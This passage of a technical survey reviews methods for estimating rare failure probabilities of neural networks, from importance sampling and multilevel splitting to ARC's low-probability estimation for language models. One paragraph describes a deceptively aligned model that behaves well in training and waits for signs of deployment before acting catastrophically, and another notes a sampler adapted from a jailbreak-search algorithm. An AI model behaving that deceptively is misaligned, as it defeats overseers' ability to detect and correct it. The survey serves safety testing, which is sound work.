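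where $\hat V$ is the sample variance of the contributions. The middle term covers ordinary sampling noise. The last term does not depend on what the run observed, and it allows for failures that the run did not find.

In the two-sided example with $a = 0.1$ and 10,000 draws, a run with no left-hand failures gives an estimate of 0.00135. The middle term adds only 0.00007, but the last term adds 0.0086 at 95% confidence. The resulting bound of 0.010 is about five times the true value, but it is correct even though the estimate is a third too low. Naive Monte Carlo would typically find 20 failures in 10,000 draws and give an exact upper limit of 0.0029, which is tighter than the importance-sampling bound.

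This does not improve for rarer failures. To bring the last term below one in a million at 95% confidence with $a = 0.1$, the tester needs 86 million draws, whereas three million naive draws without a failure would support the same limit. A sharper inequality could reduce the 86 million, but not below about 30 million. Only the nominal share of the draws can land in a region that the polytope misses, so 30 million such draws have a 5% chance of missing a region of probability $10^{-6}$ entirely.

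Importance sampling is useful when the tester wants a tight bound on a failure probability that is not extremely small. Suppose $p = 0.01$, half of the draws come from the nominal distribution, and the other half cover the failures perfectly. A bound within 1% of $p$ takes about 350,000 draws, compared with 2.7 million for naive Monte Carlo.

Both experiments by Dietrich and colleagues are of this kind. In the first, one car brakes behind another. They computed the initial set assuming the follower can brake at 8 metres per second squared, then ran the test with a follower that can brake at only 3. From $10^8$ naive draws, they estimated the failure probability to be 0.00845. The gap between the bound and this value shrank roughly in proportion to $1/N$, while the gap for naive Monte Carlo shrank like $1/\sqrt N$. The faster rate cannot continue indefinitely, because the harmless nominal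 draws keep $\hat V$ above zero, so the square-root term eventually dominates.

The second system was a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, which had to stay within a range of heights. A million draws, 85% of them from the nominal distribution, gave an upper bound of 0.0138 on the failure probability, with a one-in-a-million chance of error. Naive Monte Carlo gave a bound of 0.0143, and the true value was about 0.0137. The learned polytope missed some of the failures, but the bound remained valid because of the nominal draws. However, more than 1% of runs failed, which is common enough for naive Monte Carlo to be accurate to within a few per cent, so the experiment does not test the method on rare events.

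The following table compares the controls when the tester uses them to estimate or bound a failure probability:

| Control | What it needs | Bias | Effect on an unvisited region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive mixture | A nominal distribution with a computable density | None | Finds it at the rate of the nominal draws |
| Balance heuristic | Several proposals with computable densities | None | Helps only if one of the proposals covers it |
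| Control variates | A mixture of known densities and a regression | Negligible in large samples | None |
| Truncation | A threshold | Downward | None, and reduces its weight once a draw lands there |
| Pareto smoothing | Enough failing draws to fit the tail of their weights | Usually smaller than with truncation | None |
| Self-normalisation | A proposal that also covers harmless inputs | Shrinks like $1/n$ | None |
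| Bernstein bound | A known ceiling on the weights | Deliberately too high | Allows for it in the upper limit |

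## Reaching failures in stages instead of reweighting

Most of these controls change how much each failure counts, so they cannot correct for a part of the failure region that the proposal never reaches. Splitting does not need a separate proposal. It starts with samples from the nominal distribution, keeps the ones closest to failure, and moves from those towards the failure region in stages. All samples at a given stage count equally, so no single one can dominate the estimate.

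*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) traces the idea to the 1950s, when Kahn and Harris used it to study particle transmission and Rosenbluth and Rosenbluth used it to study the shapes of polymers. The paper compares the basic form of the method to genetic selection and mutation. Engineers call their version subset simulation.

### A product of larger probabilities

The tester chooses rising thresholds $-\infty = L_0 < L_1 < \dots < L_K = 0$ for the margin $s(x)$. An input above one threshold is also above all the earlier ones, so

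$$p = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P\bigl(s(X)\ge L_k \;\big|\; s(X)\ge L_{k-1}\bigr).$$

If the thresholds are close enough together, every factor is large enough to estimate by counting:

1. Draw $N$ inputs from the nominal distribution.
2. Record the fraction that reaches the next threshold, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are $N$ inputs again.
4. Move each copy by a number of Markov chain steps. A step proposes a small random change and rejects it if the new input falls below the threshold.
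5. Return to step 2 until the threshold is 0, then multiply the fractions.

The moves turn identical copies into new samples. They must preserve the nominal distribution above the threshold, or the later fractions will be wrong. For standard Gaussian noise, a convenient proposal is

$$x' = \frac{x + h\,g}{\sqrt{1+h^2}},$$

where $g$ is fresh nominal noise and $h$ sets the size of the step. If $x$ follows the nominal distribution, so does $x'$, so the tester only has to check the margin.

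The one-sided toy case fails at 4.75 standard deviations, with $p \approx 10^{-6}$. Splitting this probability into six factors of 0.1 gives thresholds at 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. Of 10,000 initial samples, about 1,000 pass 1.28. The tester copies these until there are 10,000 again and moves them, and about 1,000 of the new samples pass 2.33. After the sixth threshold, the estimate is $0.1^6 = 10^{-6}$, even though the event sampled at each stage has a probability of about one in ten.

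If the samples at each stage were independent, each factor would have a relative variance of $9/N$ and the whole estimate about $54/N$. Getting the error down to 10% would take 5,400 samples per stage, or 32,400 in total, against $10^8$ naive draws. For $p = 10^{-12}$ the total rises only to about 130,000. The proposal centred on the failure boundary needed 540 draws at $10^{-6}$, but the tester had to know where to centre it.

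These totals leave out the chain steps, each of which runs the network once. With 1,000 steps per move, the six-stage estimate takes about 27 million runs, which is still a quarter of the number naive Monte Carlo needs. Engineers usually save runs by counting every state of a chain as a sample, though this makes the samples more alike. Counting this way, *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that $p = 10^{-5}$ requires about 100,000 samples, compared with ten million for naive Monte Carlo.

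### The adaptive version for neural networks

Webb and colleagues introduced splitting to neural-network robustness along with their definition of the failure probability. Their algorithm, adaptive multilevel splitting, sorts the margins of the current samples and sets the next threshold so that a fraction $\rho$ of the samples, usually a tenth, passes. If that threshold would be above 0, the algorithm uses 0 and stops.

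If a network had no failures, this algorithm would run forever, because its thresholds would approach the highest margin without reaching 0. Webb and colleagues therefore set a minimum probability $P_{\min}$. The running estimate can only fall, so the algorithm stops and returns zero once the estimate drops below $P_{\min}$. A zero means the final estimate would have been below $P_{\min}$, but it doesn't prove that the network is safe.

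The experiment used the 500 collision-detection properties from earlier, with 10,000 samples and 1,000 chain steps per stage. Splitting found a failure for all 172 properties that the network can violate, including the eight that naive Monte Carlo missed with $10^{10}$ draws. Splitting took about 3 seconds per property and naive Monte Carlo took 3 minutes, but naive Monte Carlo used all $10^{10}$ draws even where failures were common and far fewer would have been enough. Splitting also returned zero for the other 328 properties, as would any method that counts observed failures.

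The two methods agreed closely for properties with $p$ above about $3\times10^{-7}$, where the naive estimates are accurate. Keeping 25% or 50% of the samples per stage instead of 10% introduced a bias for the rarer failures, and longer chains reduced that bias. Varying the number of samples between 1,000 and 100,000 made no visible difference. In theory, the algorithm is unbiased if the chains sample perfectly and the margin has a continuous distribution.

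On images, longer chains mattered more. The networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 had two hidden layers of 256 units. With 10,000 samples, 250 chain steps gave acceptable accuracy on MNIST and 1,000 gave high accuracy, while CIFAR-10 needed more steps. Each estimate took a few minutes, compared with about twenty minutes for $5\times10^9$ naive draws. The largest network was a DenseNet for CIFAR-100 with about two million parameters. Memory limited Webb and colleagues to 300 samples, but splitting agreed with the naive estimates and took 5 to 15 minutes instead of an hour. The naive estimates used only five million draws, so they are precise enough to check the result to within 10% only where $p$ is above about $2\times10^{-5}$.

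Webb and colleagues also tracked the failure probability of a small convolutional network for MNIST while they trained it to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Its failure probability under changes of up to 0.3 began to rise again after about 20 passes through the data. The verification method built into the training ran out of memory at 0.2 and 0.3, so it could not have detected the rise. $P_{\min}$ was $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$, in this experiment.

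### Replacing one sample at a time

Adaptive splitting estimates the failure probability but doesn't limit the chance of wrongly passing a network. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) limits this chance with a variant called the Last Particle algorithm. The algorithm discards only the sample with the lowest margin, makes that margin the new threshold, copies one of the other samples and moves the copy by $t$ chain steps. Each replacement multiplies the estimate by $1 - 1/N$, where $N$ is the number of samples.

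If every new sample is independent of the rest, the number of replacements before all samples are failures follows a Poisson distribution with mean $N\log(1/p)$. This makes an exact test possible. The user chooses a critical probability $p_c$ and an error rate $\alpha$, and the test passes the network if $m$ replacements do not bring every sample into the failure region. The smallest suitable $m$ satisfies

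$$P\bigl(\mathrm{Poisson}(N\log(1/p_c)) \ge m\bigr) \le \alpha.$$

A network with $p$ above $p_c$ then passes with probability at most $\alpha$. For $p_c = 10^{-30}$ and $\alpha = 1\%$, the test needs at most 167 replacements with two samples and 1,470 with 20. The two-sample test is shorter, but it more often rejects networks with $p$ below $p_c$. By the same formula, a network has a 99% chance of passing only if $p$ is below about $10^{-43}$ with two samples, or $10^{-34}$ with 20.

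Tit and colleagues calculate that a typical setup of theirs, with two samples and 50 chain steps, takes four orders of magnitude fewer calls per iteration than one with 1,000 samples and 1,000 steps. Each iteration also lowers the estimate by less, so lowering it tenfold takes about 230 calls on average, compared with a million for the larger setup. That is still more than 4,000 times fewer. However, two samples give a very poor estimate of $p$, with a relative variance of about 1,000 at $p = 10^{-6}$, so the small setup is used to reach a decision about $p_c$ instead.

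They compared the test with ERAN, a formal verifier, on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Checking five properties on each network gave 225 cases. With $p_c = 10^{-50}$, the test passed all 107 cases that ERAN proved safe and decided the six that ERAN could not. It also passed nine of the 112 cases that ERAN had found unsafe.

Tit and colleagues attribute these nine errors to a critical probability that was set too high. This explanation would require very small failure regions. The networks have five inputs, so under uniform noise a cube-shaped region with probability $10^{-50}$ would span a ten-billionth of each input's range. The failure regions could be thin or degenerate, but the chains may also have missed larger ones. Ten repetitions gave the same decisions, which is consistent with both explanations.

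On MNIST, with $p_c = 10^{-35}$, the test passed 99% of images at a noise level of 0.015 and 85% at 0.1, in about a second each. ERAN's faster, incomplete mode certified 82% and 22% at the same noise levels. The true proportion of images without any failures should lie between the two methods' results, because ERAN's incomplete mode can leave safe images unproved and the test can pass images whose failures are sufficiently rare.

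On ImageNet, the test used two samples, 20 chain steps and $p_c = 10^{-15}$. It averaged between 1,037 and 1,537 calls per image, and passed 50% to 71% of 100 images for MobileNet and 59% to 81% for ResNet50, depending on the noise. The same number of naive draws with no failures would only show that $p$ is below about 0.2% or 0.3%. The test needs so few calls only because of the chains. Its guarantee holds for any number of samples, but it is exact only when the new samples are independent, and the paper proves that independence only in the limit of infinitely many chain steps.

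### Following the network's gradients

A random step in an image with thousands of pixels seldom points towards failure. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, use the network's gradients to guide the steps. A hard threshold gives a chain no slope to follow, so they replace it with a gradual penalty. Let $V(x) = \max(-s(x), 0)$ be the distance of the margin from failure. At stage $k$ the samples follow a density proportional to $f(x)\,e^{-\beta_k V(x)}$, where $\beta_k$ rises from 0, which gives the nominal distribution, to infinity, which leaves only failures. The failure probability is again a product:

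$$p = \prod_{k=0}^{K-1} \mathbb{E}_{\beta_k}\bigl[e^{-(\beta_{k+1}-\beta_k)V(X)}\bigr].$$

This brings weights back, but only in small steps. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and in the experiments the algorithm set the next $\beta$ to keep the effective sample size at 85% to 95% of $N$. Between stages, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives each sample a random velocity and simulates its path as the gradient pushes it towards failure. A simpler version, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, takes one gradient-guided step at a time.

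On a linear model with a known answer, the gradient methods had lower errors than random steps for the same number of calls, counting a gradient as two calls. At $p = 10^{-6}$ the advantage disappeared as the number of calls grew, but at $10^{-12}$ it remained.

The MNIST test used a network with two hidden layers of 200 units and a failure probability of about $2.7\times10^{-16}$. Webb and colleagues' algorithm gave estimates several orders of magnitude too low with short chains, and needed 500 or more steps per stage to reach the right order of magnitude. The Hamiltonian method needed about ten steps per stage, and its estimates varied much less between runs. The reference value came from a much longer run of the Hamiltonian method, but the other methods' estimates also approached it as their chains grew longer.

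For ImageNet, Tit and colleagues tested one image on each of two networks, using 64 to 512 samples and tens to hundreds of thousands of calls per estimate. The reference failure probability was $3.2\times10^{-11}$ for MobileNetV2, which has 3.4 million parameters, and $1.1\times10^{-8}$ for ResNet18, which has 11 million. The gradient methods gave estimates close to both values. Webb and colleagues' algorithm underestimated the probability on MobileNetV2 and returned zero on ResNet18. Its chains had at most 200 steps on MobileNetV2, whereas Webb and colleagues had used up to 2,000 on much smaller images, so the limited number of steps may explain part of the gap.

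These results also cast doubt on the ImageNet test of 2021. In the later paper, ten random steps per stage clearly underestimated the failure probability of MobileNetV2. The earlier test moved its samples with the same kind of step, 20 at a time. If it also underestimated the failure probability, it would pass a network that should fail.

The gradient method cannot handle models without gradients, such as random forests. The user also has to tune the effective sample size for each architecture, and Tit and colleagues have no finite-sample guarantee for the method.

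### Does importance sampling scale too poorly?

Webb and colleagues chose splitting because importance sampling "is well known to scale poorly" with the number of inputs. They named the cross-entropy method as an example but did not test it. Corso and colleagues also write that splitting works better in high dimensions than the cross-entropy method, and they mention that splitting has been used on driving policies with many parameters.

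The claim is true of some proposals. Widening the noise in every pixel makes the weights useless, as the formula for Gaussian proposals showed. Learning a centre from samples is also risky. The average of 100 kept draws is off by about a tenth of a standard deviation per pixel, which multiplies the number of draws needed by thousands on MNIST and by far more on CIFAR-10. Keeping as many draws as the image has pixel values would reduce this factor to about 3. If the method keeps a tenth of each batch, this takes batches of about 8,000 draws for MNIST, 31,000 for CIFAR-10 and 1.5 million for ImageNet. These batches are large for large images, but they grow only in proportion to image size as long as the proposal's covariance stays fixed and only its centre moves.

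The claim is too broad as a statement about importance sampling in general. If the failure boundary is flat and its nearest point is known, 540 draws give a 10% error for an image of any size. Tit and Furon's attack-guided sampling was accurate on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the traffic-sign test by Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), importance sampling needed far fewer final draws than naive Monte Carlo when errors were rare.

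Tit and Furon's importance sampling method cannot handle inputs as large as ImageNet images, whereas gradient-guided splitting produced usable estimates on ImageNet, though for only two images. Splitting has no proposal centre, so it avoids the small per-pixel errors that add up there. For smaller images, a tester with a reliable attack will probably need fewer calls to the network with importance sampling, because splitting has to run chains at every stage.

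### Lost samples instead of large weights

Splitting can still miss part of the failure region, but it recovers both sides in the two-sided example with the margin that misled the cross-entropy method, $s(x) = \max(x-3,\,5(-3.2-x))$. Of the 100 draws with the highest margins among 1,000 nominal draws, only about two are on the left, which is why the cross-entropy method lost that side. Splitting copies those two draws to about 20 samples. Half of them pass the next threshold, compared with 9% of the samples on the right, and the left ends up with its correct third of the failures.

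This works only if the first batch includes left-hand draws beyond the threshold. In 12% of runs it includes none, short chain steps cannot cross the safe region from the right, and the estimate is about 0.00135 again. With 10,000 draws this almost never happens. But if the margin on the left did not change until the input failed, the first batch would have to include failures. Splitting finds such an isolated region no faster than naive Monte Carlo, so a region with probability $10^{-6}$ needs a first batch of millions.

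*Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) examines a case where splitting finds the less important region. The system has two Gaussian inputs and fails when $x_1 \ge 4$ or $x_2 \ge 5$. The first region holds 99% of the failure probability, $3.19\times10^{-5}$, but the margin at first rises much faster towards the second. At one intermediate threshold, inputs pass if $x_1 \ge 3.7$ or $x_2 \ge 2$, and only about one passing input in 200 lies on the side of the first region, so random selection can easily eliminate all the samples there.

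Their remedy, directional subset simulation, divides the input space into cones around the origin and gives each its own threshold, so that every cone keeps some samples. They ran each method 10,000 times:

| Method | Samples per stage | Average estimate | Typical error of a run | Relative standard deviation | Same for naive Monte Carlo with as many calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard splitting | 1,000 | $3.21\times10^{-5}$ | factor of 36 | 1.92 | 1.93 |
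| Directional | 1,000 | $3.39\times10^{-5}$ | factor of 2.1 | 0.87 | 1.81 |
| Standard splitting | 4,000 | $3.26\times10^{-5}$ | factor of 5 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| Directional | 4,000 | $3.25\times10^{-5}$ | factor of 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.91 |

The average over runs of standard splitting is almost exactly right, but a typical run is badly wrong. Importance sampling behaved the same way when it missed a region. Most of the bad runs lose the main region and report far too low a probability. In a few others, one or two samples that survive by chance are copied many times and represent more probability than they should. The standard deviation of standard splitting was hardly better than that of naive Monte Carlo.

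The directional results above use two well-chosen cones. When Kanjilal and Bect separated positive from negative $x_1$, the positive half contained all of the main region and part of the other, and the advantage disappeared. Images also have far too many directions to divide into cones. Splitting the noise in each MNIST pixel by sign alone would create $2^{784}$ cones.

A classifier's margin can create the same problem, because it is the highest of several margins, one for each wrong class. The class whose score rises fastest near the original image may not be the one that causes most of the failures. A tester can run splitting separately for each wrong class and add the results. This takes nine runs for MNIST and 999 for ImageNet, and it doesn't help if one class has several separate failure regions.

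The final samples all count equally, so their weights cannot show whether a failure region has been lost. Tracing the samples back to the initial draws is more informative. With six stages that each keep a tenth of the samples, and chains that mix perfectly, the failures descend from only about 3% of the initial draws. That is 270 of 10,000, but only eight of the 300 that Webb and colleagues were limited to on the DenseNet. If the chains mix slowly, the failures descend from even fewer draws, because copies stay close to the sample they came from. Repeating the whole run is also a useful check, because each run searches for failures again.

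Splitting also needs a margin that measures how close a safe input is to failing. If the tester can observe only whether the system passed or failed, there are no intermediate thresholds and the method reduces to naive Monte Carlo. Wang and colleagues build a substitute score. An encoder turns each input into a list of numbers, and the score measures how close that list is to the lists for known failures. On MNIST, this reduced the mean absolute error by a factor of 400 to 500 compared with conventional splitting, which systematically overcounted failures.

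The score requires labelled failures before the run begins, and it may not lead the run towards kinds of failure missing from those examples. The guarantee does not cover this risk, because it limits how far the estimate can rise above the probability the algorithm is tracking. A safety test needs a limit on how far the estimate can fall below the true failure probability.

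## Language models: failures on rare inputs

Splitting moves an image towards failure through many small changes to its pixels. Text has no small changes, because the smallest edit replaces a whole token. Wu and Hilton (2024), of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tested whether importance sampling still works on such inputs. They draw a random token sequence $x$ from a nominal distribution $f$ and give it to a model $M$ that always outputs its highest-scoring token. A failure is the output of one chosen token $t$, so the failure probability is

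$$p = P_{x\sim f}\bigl(M(x) = t\bigr).$$

The model is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the input. The target token stands in for harmful behaviour. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* acknowledges that, in practice, a developer worried about one token could block it.

Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight nominal distributions, including random hexadecimal strings, English words in random order and Python fragments ending in a colon. In every distribution, tokens at different positions are independent. For each model and distribution, they chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They computed the reference values from $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) naive draws, but limited each estimate to about $2^{16}$ (65,536) model calls. With that budget, naive Monte Carlo finds a token of probability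 $10^{-5}$ in about half of runs and one of probability $10^{-9}$ in about one run in 15,000.

### Reweighting each token separately

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) gives each position its own new token distribution. Let $z_t(x)$ be the model's score for the target token. The gradient of $z_t$ with respect to the input has one entry for each position $i$ and each vocabulary token $v$, which approximates how much the score would rise if $v$ stood at position $i$. Averaging this entry over many inputs gives $s_i(v)$. The proposal for position $i$ is then

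$$q_i(v) = \frac{f_i(v)\,e^{s_i(v)/T}}{Z_i}, \qquad Z_i = \sum_u f_i(u)\,e^{s_i(u)/T},$$

where the temperature $T$ controls how strongly the proposal favours high-scoring tokens. The average in $s_i$ runs over inputs from the proposal itself, so the sampler has to alternate between drawing inputs and updating the scores.

The vocabulary is finite, so the sampler can compute every $Z_i$ exactly. The importance weight of a whole input is the product over positions:

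$$w(x) = \prod_i \frac{f_i(x_i)}{q_i(x_i)} = \prod_i Z_i\,e^{-s_i(x_i)/T}.$$

ITGIS is the text version of a shifted Gaussian proposal. Multiplying the density of standard Gaussian noise by $e^{a\cdot x}$ and normalizing it gives the same noise centred at $a$, so with Gaussian inputs ITGIS would shift the centre, as the proposals around most likely failure points do.

The proposal can also under-sample failures in the same way. Suppose a string has 30 hexadecimal characters, and one character at each position scores $2T$ higher than the others. The proposal raises that character's probability from 6% to 33%. About 14% of nominal strings don't have the higher-scoring character at any position, but only six in a million proposal strings don't. A failure on one of these strings has a weight of about 24,000.

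ARC points out that ITGIS also misses interactions between tokens. Suppose the tokens are hexadecimal characters and the target score is high only when the last two match. A proposal that samples each position independently can produce matching pairs more often only by favouring particular tokens. If it favours "a" in both positions, it samples the other 15 matching pairs too rarely.

### Walking through the inputs

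Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the input as a whole. Its proposal is

$$q(x) = \frac{f(x)\,e^{z_t(x)/T}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim f}\bigl[e^{z_t(x)/T}\bigr].$$

Computing $Z$ would require a sum over all possible inputs, and nobody can draw from this distribution directly. MHIS therefore takes a random walk that visits inputs in proportion to $q$:

1. Start from a nominal input and pick a random position.
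2. Compute the gradient of the target score at that position, and draw a replacement token that the gradient favours. ARC adapted this step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that searches for jailbreak prompts.
3. Accept the new input $x'$ with probability
$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{q(x')\,\phi(x\mid x')}{q(x)\,\phi(x'\mid x)}\right),$$
where $\phi(x'\mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ from $x$. Otherwise stay at $x$.

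The constant $Z$ cancels in the acceptance ratio, but it returns in the importance weight, $w(x) = Z\,e^{-z_t(x)/T}$. The walk can supply it, because the average of $e^{-z_t(x)/T}$ under $q$ is $1/Z$. The estimate from the visited inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ is then self-normalised:

$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_j \mathbf 1\{M(x_j)=t\}\,e^{-z_t(x_j)/T}}{\sum_j e^{-z_t(x_j)/T}}.$$

The largest terms in the denominator come from ordinary inputs with a low target score, and the walk is designed to move away from these inputs. If it visits too few of them, the estimate is too high, as in the one-sided toy case. If the walk never reaches an input that produces the token, the numerator is zero, and so is the estimate.

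### When no failing input can be found

Naive Monte Carlo, importance sampling and splitting in input space all return zero unless they find at least one failing input. ARC argues that this can be an insurmountable obstacle, and gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 bits, and finding an input that produces a chosen hash is computationally infeasible. Every search-based estimate of the chosen hash's probability would therefore be zero, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of $2^{-256}$.

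The example shows that estimating a probability can be easier than finding an instance, but the estimate here is correct only as an average over all possible hashes. If the inputs are uniform over $2^{100}$ strings, every hash has a probability of either zero or at least $2^{-100}$, so $2^{-256}$ is wrong for each individual hash. If someone built a model to fail when the hash matched that of one secret string in the set, the failure probability would be $2^{-100}$, and treating the hash as random would give an estimate $2^{156}$ times too low.

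One of ARC's motivating cases is a deceptively aligned model, which behaves well in training and looks for signs that it is in deployment. ARC wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophic action on a very broad input distribution, then train the model to lower that estimate. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training on the failures found. A method that can estimate this probability without finding a failing input could offer a different training signal, but its estimate would have to reflect any structure that makes the model fail deliberately.

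ARC proposes activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and calculates how often that distribution would produce a failure. The simplest version, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), records the target token's score minus the highest score. If this difference has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, treating it as Gaussian gives $\hat p = \Phi(\mu/\sigma)$. Wu and Hilton used a slightly different formula with similar tails. Small errors in the fit can greatly change the estimate this far into the tail. With $\mu = -20$, changing $\sigma$ from 4 to 4.4 raises the estimate nearly tenfold, from $2.9\times10^{-7}$ to $2.7\times10^{-6}$.

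Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the whole activation vector just before the model converts it into token scores:

1. Collect the vectors from $n$ nominal inputs and whiten them, which means changing coordinates so that the components are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
2. Find the shortest whitened vector that makes the model output $t$. If the activations were Gaussian, this would be their most likely failure point.
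3. Split each activation into a part $a$ along that direction and a remainder $b$.
4. Combine every $a$ with every $b$, and report the fraction of the $n^2$ combinations that produce $t$.

With $2^{16}$ inputs there are $2^{32}$ combinations, as many as the draws used to compute the reference values. For each $b$, the values of $a$ that produce $t$ form an interval, so the method can sort the $a$ values once and then count quickly without checking every combination.

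The combinations are realistic only if $a$ and $b$ are independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose a failure requires both $a$ and one component of $b$ to be at least 3, and each is a standard normal variable. Independence gives a probability of $1.8\times10^{-6}$. If the two always have the same magnitude but independent random signs, they are still uncorrelated, but the true probability is 370 times as high. If large values never occur together, the true probability is zero. Wu and Hilton trace a plateau in QLD's performance to the independence assumption, and taking more samples does not reduce this kind of error.

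### Zero estimates and the Itakura-Saito loss

Wu and Hilton scored the methods with the Itakura-Saito loss,

$$L(p,\hat p) = \frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

ARC's summary prints the formula with the two probabilities exchanged, but only the order used here makes it a proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest best estimate minimises the expected loss. The loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a twofold error gives the same loss at $10^{-5}$ as at $10^{-9}$. Underestimates give a much larger loss than overestimates. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. At a factor of 100, the losses are 94 and 3.6.

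The importance samplers often found no input that produced the token and so returned an estimate of zero, which has infinite loss. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced every estimate $\hat p$ with $a\,\hat p^{\,c} + b$, choosing $a$, $b$ and $c$ to minimise the loss on the other target tokens. A zero then becomes $b$, so a method that always returns zero becomes a constant guess. The best constant under this loss is the average of the true probabilities. If these are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$, the best constant is about $1.1\times10^{-6}$, with an average loss of 2.4.

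After this correction, both importance samplers beat QLD, and QLD beat GLD, which was barely better than a constant estimate. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. ARC attributes this to larger models being less linear and more sensitive to interactions between tokens. The ranking of the methods varied between distributions.

The correction also removes systematic errors. If a method's estimates are always ten times too high, the fit divides them by ten and the method scores perfectly. The results therefore show how much information the estimates contain about the true probabilities, not how reliable the estimates are without the correction.

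### Scoring the uncorrected estimates

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that the correction requires the true probabilities, which a tester in the field would not have. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero:

$$B(p,\hat p) = p^{\alpha-2}\int_p^{\hat p} (t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

Setting $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the Itakura-Saito loss. At $\alpha = 1.5$, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor produce about the same loss, roughly 3 for a tenfold error, 16 for a hundredfold error and 59 for a thousandfold error. The small constant $\varepsilon$ determines how large the loss is for a zero.

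They also tested a new method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), which applies splitting to the activations near the model's output instead of the input tokens. Activations are continuous, so small steps are possible again. The method fits a heavy-tailed distribution to 65,536 whitened activations, then moves 2,000 samples through rising thresholds of the target token's margin over its nearest rival. On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the average losses at $\alpha = 1.5$ were:

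| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 |
| Answering $10^{-7}$ for every token | at most 16 | at most 16 | at most 16 |

ITGIS still outperforms MHIS on the smallest model, and the reverse holds on the largest, but QLD now beats both. Part of the change comes from Parulekar and Liu's fix to a bug in the public QLD code. Most of it probably comes from scoring the raw estimates, since the importance samplers often gave estimates of zero. At this setting, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 30 for a token of probability $10^{-9}$ and about 330 at $10^{-7}$. Zeros on the rarest tokens alone cannot explain average losses of several hundred, so the samplers must also have made large errors on more common tokens.

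The last row follows from the formula and isn't one of their experiments. Every true probability in the benchmark lies within a factor of 100 of $10^{-7}$, so the loss for this constant answer never exceeds 16. All four methods have a higher average loss. QLD's estimates are too high in general, the importance samplers often return zero, and GA-AMLS is far too low for some tokens. Wu and Hilton's corrected results show that the samplers' estimates, unlike the constant, help identify which tokens are more likely. But a tester who used the raw estimates without correcting them would often be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

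With $\alpha = 2$, the loss penalizes underestimates heavily, and QLD has a lower loss than GA-AMLS on every model. On the one-layer model, QLD's average loss is 8 and GA-AMLS's is 670, while the importance samplers' losses are in the tens or hundreds of thousands. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, but this loss penalizes overestimates only lightly. GA-AMLS's estimates are centred closer to the truth, but its occasional large underestimates raise its average loss.

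The reference values are also noisy. A token of probability $10^{-9}$ appears only about four times in $2^{32}$ draws, giving a relative standard error of 48%. This noise is small compared with the methods' errors, but when Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the noisiest references, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently at $\alpha = 1.5$. GA-AMLS had its greatest advantage on rare tokens. On the two-layer model, its loss was 89 against QLD's 15 for tokens with at least 2,000 reference hits.

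GA-AMLS avoids searching for a failing input by sampling activations from an assumed distribution, so its estimate depends on that distribution's tail. Parulekar and Liu varied the tail for 12 target tokens on hexadecimal strings. With a Gaussian distribution, 11 estimates were at least a thousand times too low. The heavier tail used in the main experiments reduced this number to one, and a still heavier tail reduced it to zero. Repeated runs do not reveal these errors, which range over orders of magnitude across tokens, because the estimates for any one token typically agree to within about 25%. Some sampled activations may also correspond to no possible input.

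Each GA-AMLS estimate takes three to seven times as long as one from ITGIS or MHIS, and 300 to 400 times as long as one from QLD. All the evidence comes from models with at most four layers. Parulekar and Liu also describe work by Wilson Wu, Hilton and others on estimating the output of wide networks with random weights without sampling. This method can outperform Monte Carlo, including on rare events, but trained networks have structure that random weights lack.

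### Larger models and more realistic failures

The importance samplers have not scaled easily. Cao, Betancourt and colleagues, in *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, made MHIS faster by using a quick gradient test to reject poor replacement tokens before running the model on them. On the one-layer model, this cut running time by 16.4% with comparable accuracy. On GPT-2, both versions gave estimates that were far from the reference values and tended to be too low. Cao and colleagues suspect that, with $2^{16}$ model calls and probabilities near $10^{-9}$, the walk rarely reaches the failure region and the effective sample size is tiny. Faster rejection does not solve that problem. ARC notes that more advanced samplers, such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, might have done better than ITGIS and MHIS.

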